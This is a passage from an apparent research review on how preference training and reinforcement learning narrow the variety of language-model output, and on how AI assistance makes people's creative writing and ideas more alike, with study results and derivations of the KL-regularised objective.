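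RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety on story prompts, and its stories won only about half of their comparisons with the base model's. None of its rewards concerned fiction, so there was little in its training to improve its stories or narrow their range. The amount of variety kept also depended on the reward. The versions trained on code, where a program either passes its tests or fails, kept 88% of the base model's variety across all tasks, while the version trained to follow format instructions kept 99%. RL-Zero also solved only 50% to 61% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions, compared with 93% for Think. It is evidence that reinforcement learning needn't cause a collapse in variety, but it isn't a finished alternative to the usual training recipe.

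### How stories change at each stage

Stories can become more alike in plot, tone or the way they move from one subject to the next. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these changes, using the base, SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model. They cut human stories off at 40%, 60%, 80% or 90% of their length, had each checkpoint write the rest five times, and compared the results with the author's own ending. Of the stories, 3,023 appeared in *The New Yorker* between 1945 and 2019. Another 230 came from Tell Me a Story, a collection that 28 writers produced from prompts in workshops, and 100 came from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish.

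To follow the theme, the researchers embedded every sentence and measured its distance from the one before. They then divided the standard deviation of these jumps by their mean. A story that lingers on a subject and then leaps to another scores high, while one that moves in equal steps scores low. For style, they used an embedding model trained to ignore content, and measured both the spread between stories and the distance from human writing. These are the results for the *New Yorker* stories:

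| Measure | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of thematic jumps | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Spread of style between stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Distance from human style | – | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

As they moved through their subjects, the trained models made slightly larger jumps on average than the human authors, but the jumps were more regular. The base model's style varied six times as much as the human authors' style, but after SFT it varied slightly less than theirs.

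The spread of style among five continuations of the same opening is closer to what someone notices after asking for several bear stories, and it fell mostly after SFT. SFT reduced it by only 17%, but after DPO and RLVR it was around 40% of the base model's level. SFT therefore did most to make different stories sound alike, while the later stages, especially DPO, did most to make repeated answers to one prompt sound alike. In Karouzos and colleagues' Think models, by contrast, SFT caused most of the loss of variety among repeated answers. The two studies used models of different sizes and measured different properties, so neither result rules out the other.

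A classifier also labelled the emotion in each sentence. Conflict fell from about 47% of sentences in the base model to 7.5% by the end of training, compared with 20% in the human endings. Surprise and curiosity fell from 33% to 13%, compared with 21% in the human endings. Neutral sentences rose from 13% to 45%, compared with 29% in the human endings. Sadness and warmth changed little after SFT.

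Post-training pushed the model past the human level on each of these emotions, but left it no further from that level than the base model had been. Conflict went from 27 points above the human level to about 12 below it, surprise and curiosity from 12 above to 8 below, and neutral sentences from 16 below to 16 above. These figures contradict Li and colleagues' claim that the trained model ended up further from human writing, which is part of their case against the view that post-training works like a good editor and tones down overwrought prose. They also checked the finished Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 assistants, in which conflict, surprise and curiosity together made up 33% to 39% of sentences. That is much closer to the 41% in human writing than the 55% to 68% in the assistants' base models. The editor comparison fails more clearly on style, where each stage up to DPO took the model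 further from *New Yorker* prose.

*New Yorker* fiction loses the most because it starts furthest from where all the continuations end up. In the human endings, conflict, surprise and curiosity together accounted for 41% of sentences in *New Yorker* stories, 26.5% in Tell Me a Story and 23% in StoryStar. After training, the three figures were within 3.3 points of each other, at 20% or a little lower, a fall of about 21 points for *The New Yorker* and only 6 or 7 for the others. Style converged even more, and was nearly the same whichever collection the opening came from. The pattern doesn't hold for theme, where the human StoryStar endings were the most uneven to begin with. A small gap between human and model endings shows only that amateur fiction already resembled the model's default, not that the model writes it well.

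The comparison between the base model and the SFT checkpoint changes both the training and the prompt, because the base model received only the raw opening while the later checkpoints also received an instruction in chat format. The study measured regularity but had no human readers, so whether people find the more regular stories duller is still untested.

### Variety among good answers

The strongest challenge to the usual account comes from measuring variety only among outputs that meet a quality standard. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. They wrote 108 programming prompts that described the input but left the program's purpose open. They counted a program as valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input,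 and treated two valid programs as the same if their outputs matched on every test input.

The preference-trained models were often less varied by ordinary measures, but they produced more distinct valid programs than the base and SFT models. Although their valid programs were still less varied as a group, there were many more of them. For example, if each model writes 100 programs, a base model might produce 20 that work, 18 of them distinct, while a preference-trained model might produce 80 that work, 40 of them distinct. The preference-trained model's working programs repeat each other more, but the user still gets more than twice as many distinct ones.

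The researchers found a similar advantage on 100 story prompts, but the scoring needs a closer look. GPT-4.1 mini rated each story's quality and the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1, and the score for a pair was

quality of A × quality of B × (1 − similarity)

Two polished bear stories with a quality of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.6 score 0.32, while two rougher ones with a quality of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.2 score 0.20. The more similar pair scores higher because the formula counts quality twice. That may suit someone who needs publishable text immediately, but a novelist looking for a starting point might well choose the rougher pair. The judge may also be biased towards the kind of writing that preference training encourages, and would then give the base model's odder stories lower scores. The result for code doesn't depend on a judge's taste, although a program that runs isn't necessarily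 useful.

These results are compatible with those of Karouzos and colleagues, because training can make good answers both more common and more alike. The increase in good answers may matter more to a user who draws ten answers, but the loss of variety may matter more with a thousand draws and a way to filter them, because that is enough draws for the base model's rare good answers to appear.

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, started from the same SFT checkpoint of a LLaMA model and trained separate versions with PPO (the reinforcement learning algorithm in classic RLHF), DPO, KTO and ORPO. KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad, while ORPO adds a preference term to ordinary SFT and needs no reference model. Averaged over three measures, variety was similar for all the methods. Measured by embedding distance alone, every method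 except ORPO had less variety than the SFT model.

ORPO may have kept its variety by changing the model less. On two sets of harmful requests unlike those in training, the SFT model complied with 58% and 91%, the ORPO model with 42% and 46%, and the DPO model with 11% and 2%. The methods also used different settings, including different values of β, so the comparison doesn't show which would keep the most variety at equal safety. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1.0 made every version's answers more varied but somewhat less concise.

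*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) argues that alignment doesn't cause the "AI voice". The study compared how often 24 features, such as headers, bullet points, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", appear in model output and in human text. In four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the difference in overuse was never statistically significant. But overuse was 138%, 174% and 1,194% higher in the instruction-tuned model in three pairs, and 14% lower in the fourth. With 24 features of very different frequencies, a test can easily miss changes of that size, so the lack of significance isn't evidence that alignment has no effect.

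Of the 13 models the study compared, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B overused "delve into" the most. So some of the assistant manner was apparently there before post-training, perhaps because the web text the model learned from already included AI writing. These counts measure how far a model's habits differ from human ones, not how far its answers differ from each other.

### Testing one's own model

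The same method can reduce variety slightly in one training recipe and severely in another, so a developer can't look up the stage responsible in a paper. Finding it requires sampling perhaps 16 answers per prompt from a checkpoint of each stage, using prompts from the intended use. A test on summaries or arithmetic isn't adequate for a fiction assistant. The comparison is worth running both at one shared temperature and at each checkpoint's recommended settings.

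If the base model is given only the request, its variety will be mostly noise. Putting a few examples of requests followed by stories before the real request usually helps. The SFT checkpoint should get the same examples, so that a difference in prompt format isn't mistaken for an effect of training. For quality, comparing against the SFT model is more informative than comparing against the base model, which nearly any assistant can beat.

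The developer should then set a minimum standard before looking at the results, and record how many answers pass it and how different those answers are. If few answers pass, more variety will mostly add bad stories, but if nearly all pass and they share one plot, the training has narrowed too far. Comparing answers to different prompts would also catch a model that gives every story the same voice. Long answers need extra care, since one reply that lists five plots may be more useful than five replies with one plot each.

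A drop in variety after a given stage is only a clue to the cause, so the next step is to repeat that stage with one thing changed. If the drop comes at SFT, the first change to try is using answers from more sources, because Karouzos and colleagues advise against relying on one or two teacher models where variety matters. If it comes at DPO, the developer can retrain on the same pairs from a more varied SFT checkpoint, which would help separate the effect of the pairs from that of the starting point. Someone with only chat access can't run these tests, but can still measure whether the finished product's output is varied enough for the job.

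## Effects on divergent thinking and idea generation

A model's stories can grow more alike in phrasing, tone or ideas. The ideas matter most to someone who uses a model for brainstorming, and users might also carry them into their own work. Some researchers compare models' ideas with people's, and others compare people who write with a model with people who write alone. Few of these researchers set out to test preference training, so the narrowing they report may have other causes.

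### Original answers that resemble each other

For *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett gave three creativity tests to 22 models and to 102 people from an online panel. In the Alternative Uses Test, respondents listed uses for five everyday objects, such as a fork. In the Divergent Association Task, they named ten unrelated nouns. In Forward Flow, they were given a starting word, such as "bear", and wrote a chain of up to 20 words, each the next one to come to mind. To measure variety, Wenger and Kenett compared seven models, each from a different developer, because models from the same developer might be unusually similar.

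In the table, originality is the embedding distance between a respondent's answers and the prompt, or between the words in a chain or list. Variety is the mean distance between the answers of different respondents.

| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Variety, models | Variety, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward Flow | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
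| Ten unrelated nouns | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models did about as well as the people, but as a group they varied much less. The difference was between 1.4 and 2.2 standard deviations, and psychologists usually consider 0.8 large. Some of the gap on the alternative uses task may come from the form of the answers. Among single-word uses alone, the models scored 0.708 for variability and the people 0.850, a gap about half the original size.

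Changing models didn't help much either. On a longer list of objects, five versions of Meta's Llama differed from each other almost as much (0.441) as models from different developers did (0.445).

Neither measure reflects the quality of an idea. A use for a fork scores well if it has little to do with forks, even if nobody could carry it out, so some of the extra human variety may come from bad ideas. Bad ideas are unlikely to explain a gap this wide on all three tests, but the study doesn't show how much of the human variety came from good ones.

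### The same ideas from different companies' models

*Artificial Hivemind* used real users' chatbot requests rather than psychologists' tests. Jiang and colleagues gave 100 open-ended requests to 25 models and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. Average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some answers shared exact wording. Asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen gave the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself".

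Another of the paper's measures is easier to interpret, because the baseline for these similarity scores is weak. For each request, the researchers took the 50 most similar of the 1,250 answers and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. It would be one if every model had its own distinct answers, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that it would be about 22 if it made no difference which model wrote an answer. So the models overlap a good deal but still have recognizable habits of their own.

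Nobody knows how similar people's answers to the same requests would be. When Schaeffer and colleagues labelled the metaphors for time in answers from 43 of the original study's models, 90% contained a river and only 3% involved weaving, which the original paper had described as the second main idea. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus and might well choose it too if given the same request, so the models may have faithfully copied a human cliché.

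Jiang and colleagues mention pretraining data, alignment and contamination from other models' output as possible reasons why different models agree, but don't claim to know the cause. One of their findings points towards preference training. They had 25 people rate each of 750 answers, and compared the average ratings with the scores of several reward models. The scores matched the ratings less well among answers that people considered about equally good. A reward model that scores equally good answers differently would push training towards one of them even though it is no better. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because almost any correlation falls when the items compared differ less in quality.

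### Stories with an average plot

Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) compared human and model stories in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* They took 44 prompts from a Reddit forum for amateur fiction, with two human stories for each. Every human story had 200 to 300 words and at least 100 upvotes, and the two stories for each prompt were posted within 15 minutes of each other, so neither writer was likely to have borrowed from the other. Ten models then wrote two stories per prompt.

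Annotators read a story and two candidates, then chose the candidate whose narrative was more similar to the story's. The two annotators for each set agreed 86% of the time. When a model wrote the first story, and a different model and a person each wrote a candidate, annotators chose the model's candidate 91% of the time.

In a larger test of 53,240 sets, GPT-5 reduced each story to its themes, actions and outcomes, and an embedding model compared the results. This method agreed with the annotators 82% of the time. For most of the larger models, a story matched the same model's second story in 80% to 90% of comparisons. A human story matched the other human story, rather than the model's story, only 31% of the time. That figure would be 50% if human and model stories were interchangeable.

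When models write average stories, a person's story can resemble a model's more than it resembles another person's. Suppose plots lie along a line, with human stories spread evenly from end to end and every model story at the midpoint. A human story would then be closer to the model stories than to another human story about 62% of the time, even though the models produced only one plot.

The pattern was strongest for the most capable models. When the model-written stories came from four large models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, GPT-5 matched a human story with the other human story in only 7% of the comparisons it was most confident about. The figure was 50% for three versions of a small Olmo model, because their stories resembled each other but not the human ones. Thennal D K and Hatzel conclude that larger models have moved closer to the typical human story but still produce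 a narrower range of stories than humans do. The two groups of models differ in more than size, so the cause of this change is uncertain.

### What happens to the people who use them

A model with a narrow range of ideas does little harm if its users ignore the repetitive ones. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) studied how writers respond to a model's suggestions. They hired 38 experienced writers to produce short argumentative essays on topics such as what students should learn in school. In each session, a writer completed three essays on different topics and in random order: one alone, one with the base model GPT-3 and one with the preference-trained InstructGPT. When using a model, writers could press the tab key to see five possible continuations, then accept, edit or reject them. The experiment produced 300 essays, ten per topic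 in each condition.

The writers used the two models in much the same way. They asked for suggestions about nine times per essay and accepted about 70% of them, and each model supplied about a third of the text. The researchers then used GPT-3.5 to condense every essay into a list of key points.

| Measure | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of key points between essays | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
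| Share of key points that were distinct | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |
| Share of five-word sequences that were distinct | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

The key points of essays written with InstructGPT were about 8% more similar to one another than those of essays people wrote alone. The increase was statistically significant for InstructGPT but not for GPT-3. But GPT-3's results fall between those for InstructGPT and writing alone in every row, so GPT-3 may have had a smaller effect that 100 essays were too few to detect.

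Because the software logged every keystroke, Padmakumar and He could separate the writers' own text from the model's. The points that writers contributed themselves were no more alike with InstructGPT than with GPT-3. The extra repetition came from InstructGPT's text. Its five suggestions were also more alike than GPT-3's (average similarity 0.20, compared with 0.11), so the essays converged because writers accepted similar suggestions.

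That was after a single session, and longer use might change people more. *AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化* (刘, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on AI and cultural sameness, describes an experiment in which researchers secretly biased an autocomplete tool for or against social media. The tool influenced what people wrote, and surveys several weeks later still found an effect on their opinions.

Doshi and Hauser's 2024 experiment used the same set of stories to measure both the benefit to individual writers and the drawback for the group. Lee (2026) describes its design in *AI로 쓴 글은 왜 다 비슷할까*, a Korean review of this research. Some of the 293 writers worked alone, some could get one story idea from an AI model, and the rest could get up to five. Six hundred people then rated the stories. Stories by writers with access to up to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than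 stories by writers working alone. Among the less creative writers, the gain in novelty was nearly 11%.

But the assisted stories were also more similar to each other. When writers could get one idea, similarity rose by 10.7% of the range found among the unaided stories. It rose by 8.9% of that range when they could get five. Having more ideas to choose from didn't remove the effect, and the difference between the two figures is too small to support a conclusion.

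In a 2024 brainstorming experiment with 36 people, Anderson, Shah and Kreminski found that ideas people produced with ChatGPT clustered more closely in meaning than ideas they produced without it, according to *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026). The paper also cites Moon, Green and Kushlev, who compared finished essays and found that human essays added roughly two to eight times as much to the variety of the collection as GPT-4's did. GPT-4 wrote its essays by itself, so this comparison suggests what happens when people leave all the writing to a model.

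### How large the effect is

The best available estimate comes from *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), which pooled 61 effect sizes from 19 studies of people creating things with AI. It found a small but statistically significant increase in the similarity of different people's work, which publication bias (the tendency of journals to print positive results) didn't explain. The conference version, *Generative AI makes creative output more homogeneous* (2026), gives the average effect as 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen score from the AI group would exceed one from the other group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect.

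This is much smaller than the difference of 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations that Wenger and Kenett found between models and people. The two analyses measure different things, so the comparison is rough. Still, people reject some suggestions, change others and add their own ideas, so their work is probably less uniform than the models'.

The effect was larger for tasks that restricted the subject of the ideas than for open-ended tests of divergent thinking. For example, asking for ways to cut food waste in a school canteen leaves fewer directions to explore than asking for uses of a brick. Much brainstorming at work is restricted in this way, so standard creativity tests may understate the problem there.

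De Rooij and Biskjaer also found a small reduction in variety in studies of real-world settings. In PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, they compare the reduction to fixation, a well-established effect in which seeing an example limits the ideas people have afterwards. Examples from another person can cause fixation too, but an AI model adds scale, because millions of people may be looking at similar examples at once.

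Language models seem to change a text's style more than its ideas when they rewrite it. In a study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, Sourati and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts, including news articles, Reddit stories and academic papers. They also had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite thousands of human texts. According to Nature Asia's press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the rewriting reduced the variation in writing complexity by 21% to 50%. Yet in 87% of cases, the rewritten text scored above 0.95 for similarity in meaning to the original. If someone asks a model to polish a finished story, the plot will probably survive better than the author's voice.

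Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) reports that variation in published writing dropped sharply when ChatGPT appeared, then continued to fall as more people used language models. The timing suggests that language models contributed, but changes in who was writing and where could also explain the decline. Less varied writing also doesn't show that the writers had fewer ideas.

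### Research proposals

A narrow supply of ideas could harm research. In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto asked 49 natural language processing researchers to write project proposals and had a language model write others on the same topics. Seventy-nine researchers reviewed the proposals without knowing which ones the model had written. They rated the model's proposals as more novel, though perhaps slightly less feasible.

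Si and colleagues had a language model generate 4,000 short ideas per topic, but only about 200 remained after they removed near-duplicates. Reviewers saw proposals based on the best of those 200, one at a time, so their novelty ratings couldn't reflect the repetition.

In a 2025 follow-up, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned proposal. When reviewers judged the finished projects, scores fell much further for the model's ideas than for the human ones, on both novelty and effectiveness, and the model's earlier lead disappeared. The model dates from 2024, and current models are much better at research, so the result is stronger evidence of the risk of judging ideas on paper than of what models can do now.

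Published science also shows some signs of convergence. 刘's report mentions an analysis of more than 400,000 papers, which found that authors published more after ChatGPT's release and that their papers became more alike in content and language. Some of that similarity could come from researchers moving into the same fashionable subjects, whether or not they used AI.

### How much of this preference training explains

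Most of these experiments compare an assistant with people, or people who have an assistant with people who don't. The results therefore combine the effects of all the assistant's training, from web text to the last round of reinforcement learning. In the second kind of experiment, they also include the effect of receiving suggestions at all. Wenger and Kenett tested only finished assistants, so their study can't show whether pretraining, SFT or preference training made the models similar. Doshi and Hauser had no group of writers who received ideas from another person. Such a group would have helped to separate the influence of AI from ordinary fixation.

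Padmakumar and He's comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of preference training because it includes a base model, but the two models also differ in other ways. Their InstructGPT model was text-davinci-003, from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series, while their GPT-3 model was the original davinci. The newer model therefore had a different base model as well as SFT and preference training, and any of these could have made its suggestions more alike.

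The clearest evidence about ideas comes from three Olmo checkpoints in Thennal D K and Hatzel's study, which are the same model after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The SFT version repeated its own plots least. In the large test, two of its stories matched in 63% of comparisons, the lowest rate among the ten models. On a different automatic measure, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 reduced the SFT version's self-matching rate from 99% to 77% but had little effect on the other two checkpoints.

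That is good evidence that DPO made this model's plots more repetitive, but not that it caused the whole gap between models and people, since even the SFT model's stories were rarely closer to a human story than to another model's. The researchers also couldn't measure how much variety SFT had already removed, because they left out the base model, which failed to write coherent stories of the right length.

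A direct test would give separate groups of writers suggestions from the base, SFT and preference-trained versions of one model, and give another group suggestions from people. None of the experiments on writers described here did this. Assistants seem to make people's ideas somewhat more alike, and preference training probably contributes, but nobody has measured how much.

### Individual gain and collective loss

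In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, each writer had a good reason to accept AI help, because readers liked the assisted stories better. But those stories were also more similar to one another, which was worse for readers of the whole collection, and no single writer could have prevented that by refusing help. The individual gain isn't guaranteed, though. An earlier analysis of 17 experiments, Biskjaer and de Rooij's *Generative AI has not (yet?) surpassed humans in creative idea generation*, found only a small and statistically nonsignificant advantage for AI ideas over human ones.

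Whether the trade is worth making depends on how many of the ideas someone will use. A parent who needs one bear story at bedtime loses nothing if other families hear the same one, but an editor choosing the best of 100 pitches benefits from variety. If the pitches are independent and their quality follows a bell curve, the best will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, compared with about 1.9 if they contain only 20 distinct ideas. An assistant would have to raise the average by 0.6 standard deviations to make up the difference. The average effect in de Rooij and Biskjaer's analysis gives no reason to expect a loss that severe among people who use AI, but Si and colleagues saw a steeper loss when a model worked alone.

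Some researchers think culture will resist becoming more uniform. 刘's report cites the cognitive anthropologist Alberto Acerbi, who points out that globalization has reduced some kinds of variety, such as the number of languages, while new small-scale cultures have kept appearing. People also like to be distinctive. Many now avoid words and sentence patterns that sound like AI, partly because they fear readers will think a machine wrote their work. This could plausibly keep styles varied, but it is less likely to keep ideas varied, because a writer can remove every suspicious phrase from a story and still have the same plot the AI offered other users.

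Another reply is that users can vary their prompts, but the results on this conflict. Wenger and Kenett told models to be as "novel, original, and bold as possible" and promised them $200 for the highest score. Variety on the Alternative Uses Test rose from 0.459 to 0.576, closing about 42% of the gap with people. They consider this a minor improvement, although it seems fairly large for a change of wording. Asking for bland and unoriginal answers also raised variety, to 0.492, so some of the gain may have come simply from replacing the default prompt.

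*IDEAFix* (2026) tested prompts meant to break fixation. The prompts made individual ideas more novel, but the models' ideas stayed within a shared range and leaned heavily toward digital technology. Thennal D K and Hatzel showed models all the earlier stories and told them to write something as different as possible, but the new stories were still much closer to each other than to human ones.

Giving different people different prompts has produced more encouraging results. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment by using ten AI personas to supply the plot ideas. The resulting stories were about as varied as those people wrote unaided, which seriously challenges the view that convergence is unavoidable. The paper attributes the original loss of variety to everyone receiving ideas from the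 same set-up.

Users may not create this variety themselves. The researchers arranged it in advance, while an ordinary user can't see what everyone else is getting and has no particular reason to ask for something different. The company or teacher who sets up the tool is better placed to arrange it. There is little evidence about which arrangements work outside a single experiment. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) notes that existing studies cover only a few fixed combinations of models, tasks and users.

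## Why preference training narrows output

RLHF can turn a slight preference for one answer, such as a particular story about a bear, into near-total repetition, even when the reward model is accurate and the training works perfectly. Raters' tastes, the examples a model imitated earlier and the formatting of a conversation can each narrow its answers further.

### What the objective asks for

Korbak and Perez were right that the ideal solution to RLHF with a KL penalty can contain many different stories, but how many depends on the rewards and on β. Let π(y) be the probability that the model in training gives answer y, π_ref(y) the reference model's probability for the same answer, and R(y) its reward. The quantity to maximize is

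Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

To find the maximum, define a new distribution

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging this gives R(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z. If we put that in place of R(y) in the first formula, the π_ref terms cancel and leave

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Training can't change Z. A KL divergence is never negative, and is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so the best possible model is π* itself. Dividing one answer's probability by another's removes Z:

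π*(A) / π*(B) = (π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)) × e^((R(A) − R(B)) / β)

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this ratio to argue that the objective itself often has a repetitive solution. If the reference model is equally likely to write either of two bear stories, and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, a value the researchers call common, the higher-reward story becomes e^100 (about 2.7 × 10^43) times as likely as the other. Yet under the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 0.1 means that raters would choose that story only 52.5% of the time. At β = 0.1, the story would be only 2.7 times as likely as the other.

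If the two rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the ratio stays the same as in the reference model at any β. A plot that was 15 times as common as another stays 15 times as common. This is usual in RLVR, where every correct answer earns the same reward. GX-Chen and colleagues count it as a failure too, because a rare correct answer stays rare. But it is a failure to widen the model's range, since the correct answers at this optimum would be exactly as varied as the reference model's.

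When two answers differ in both reward and starting probability, β determines which one the trained model gives more often. In one of the paper's simulations, two good answers have rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, and the reference model gives the lower-scoring one about 6.7 times as often. The two become equally likely at a β of about 0.13. At 0.15, the lower-scoring answer is still 1.3 times as likely as the other. At 0.10, the higher-scoring answer is 1.8 times as likely, and below about 0.06 it is more than ten times as likely. Raising β keeps both answers, but it also keeps more of the reference model's bad ones. Some researchers have recommended measuring the KL divergence in the opposite direction to increase variety, but this changes the formula without reliably solving the problem.

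Developers stop training long before a model reaches π*, and some omit the penalty altogether. According to Karouzos and colleagues, Olmo 3's RLVR stage had none. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore study the route that training takes. In their simplified model, each answer has one adjustable score, and the logarithm of the ratio between answers A and B changes at the rate

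p_A × a_A − p_B × a_B

where p is an answer's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the average reward. Suppose A and B are both correct, with probabilities of 40% and 20%, and the other 40% of answers are wrong. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.6 and both correct answers have an advantage of 0.4. The rate is then 0.16 − 0.08 = 0.08, so A pulls further ahead of B even though they earn the same reward. The growth slows as the wrong answers disappear, because the advantages shrink towards zero.

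A KL penalty pulls the model back towards the reference model, and the optimum with a penalty keeps the probability ratio between equally rewarded answers the same as in the reference model. Sinha and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that collapse is inevitable under this objective with or without a penalty. Their account fits RLVR better when there is no penalty.

### Raters who prefer the familiar

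Equal rewards protect the reference model's variety only if raters really do reward equally good answers equally. *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper better known for its prompting method, argues that they don't. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like things they have met before and find easy to process. The paper calls the resulting preference for conventional text typicality bias, and models the reward as

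R(y) = true quality(y) + α × log π_ref(y)

A base model gives high probability to text that resembles what it has read, so log π_ref stands in for familiarity, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for π* gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × e^(true quality(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which increases the lead of answers that were already common. In an invented example, the base model tells three equally good jokes about a bear 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. Without the bias, they would keep those shares. With an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.1, γ is 6, and the shares become about 98.5%, 1.5% and 0.002%. The bias can therefore nearly eliminate jokes that are as good as the most common one.

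To test for the bias, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset that rates answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Across 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer to which a base model assigned a higher likelihood also tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 using GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer's chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating was 17 to 19 percentage points greater when the difference in likelihood was one standard deviation above average than when it was one below.

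This is good evidence that likelihood predicts ratings, but weaker evidence of a bias. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer or better organized, and a base model may well assign that one a higher likelihood. HelpSteer also consists largely of requests for help, where correctness makes sense as a rating, so it provides little evidence about stories or jokes.

The estimates also can't go straight into the formula for γ. The researchers fitted α to the average log-likelihood per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the sum over its tokens. For a 200-token answer, an α of 0.57 per token corresponds to about 0.003 for the whole text. At β = 0.1 that makes γ about 1.03, compared with 6.7 using 0.57 directly. The effect is larger for short answers and small values of β. If the three jokes were each 20 tokens long, their shares would become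 about 66%, 27% and 7% at β = 0.1, and 93%, 6.5% and 0.1% at β = 0.01. So typicality bias could matter a great deal for one-line jokes, but it would have to be stronger than this to explain much of the repetition in long stories.

The paper also reports that, across four preference datasets, five base models assigned a higher probability to the preferred answer in 51.6% to 61.7% of cases. GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one of these datasets, so any bias towards probable text isn't confined to human raters. But this test didn't control for quality, and good answers may simply be more probable. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds a related bias in reward models, whose scores correlate with how likely a text is under particular language models relative to others. A reward model can therefore favour one model's style even if no rater meant to.

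### When raters disagree

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if a share p of raters prefers story A to story B, A's reward exceeds B's by log(p / (1 − p)). If the reference model is equally likely to write either story, the formula for π* raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give the example of an 80% majority at β = 0.1. The odds of 4 to 1 become 4^10 to 1, or about a million to one, so the model writes the majority's favourite 99.9999% of the time. Slocum et al. report that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1.

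Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) consider raters who split 51% to 49% between two answers in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. The trained model would give the majority's answer about 60% of the time with a penalty weight (β) of 0.1, 98% of the time with a β of 0.01, and every time with no penalty. With a β of 1, it would reproduce the raters' split exactly.

That holds only if the reference model is equally likely to produce either answer. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a bear story set in a circus, but the reference model writes it 10% of the time and the rival story 90%. After training at β = 1, the circus story appears only 14% of the time. Xiao and colleagues show that this distortion remains even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the reference model almost never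 gives one of the answers, and no realistic reward can make that answer common.

They looked for it in Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B by sampling two answers to each prompt. The reference model usually gave one of the two nearly all of their combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. A large imbalance is likely between any two long texts, especially if one is longer, because the probability of each is the product of hundreds of token probabilities. A model can therefore give one wording of the circus story a tiny probability and still tell that story often in other words.

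Slocum and colleagues note that amplifying the majority somewhat can be useful, because much of the disagreement between raters may come from carelessness or chance. If two-thirds of raters choose the better-written story and the rest misread it, following the majority gives everyone a better story. But if the other third prefers stranger fiction, following the majority gives those readers none of it, and comparisons alone can't distinguish this case from the first.

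### The lighthouse keeper called Elias

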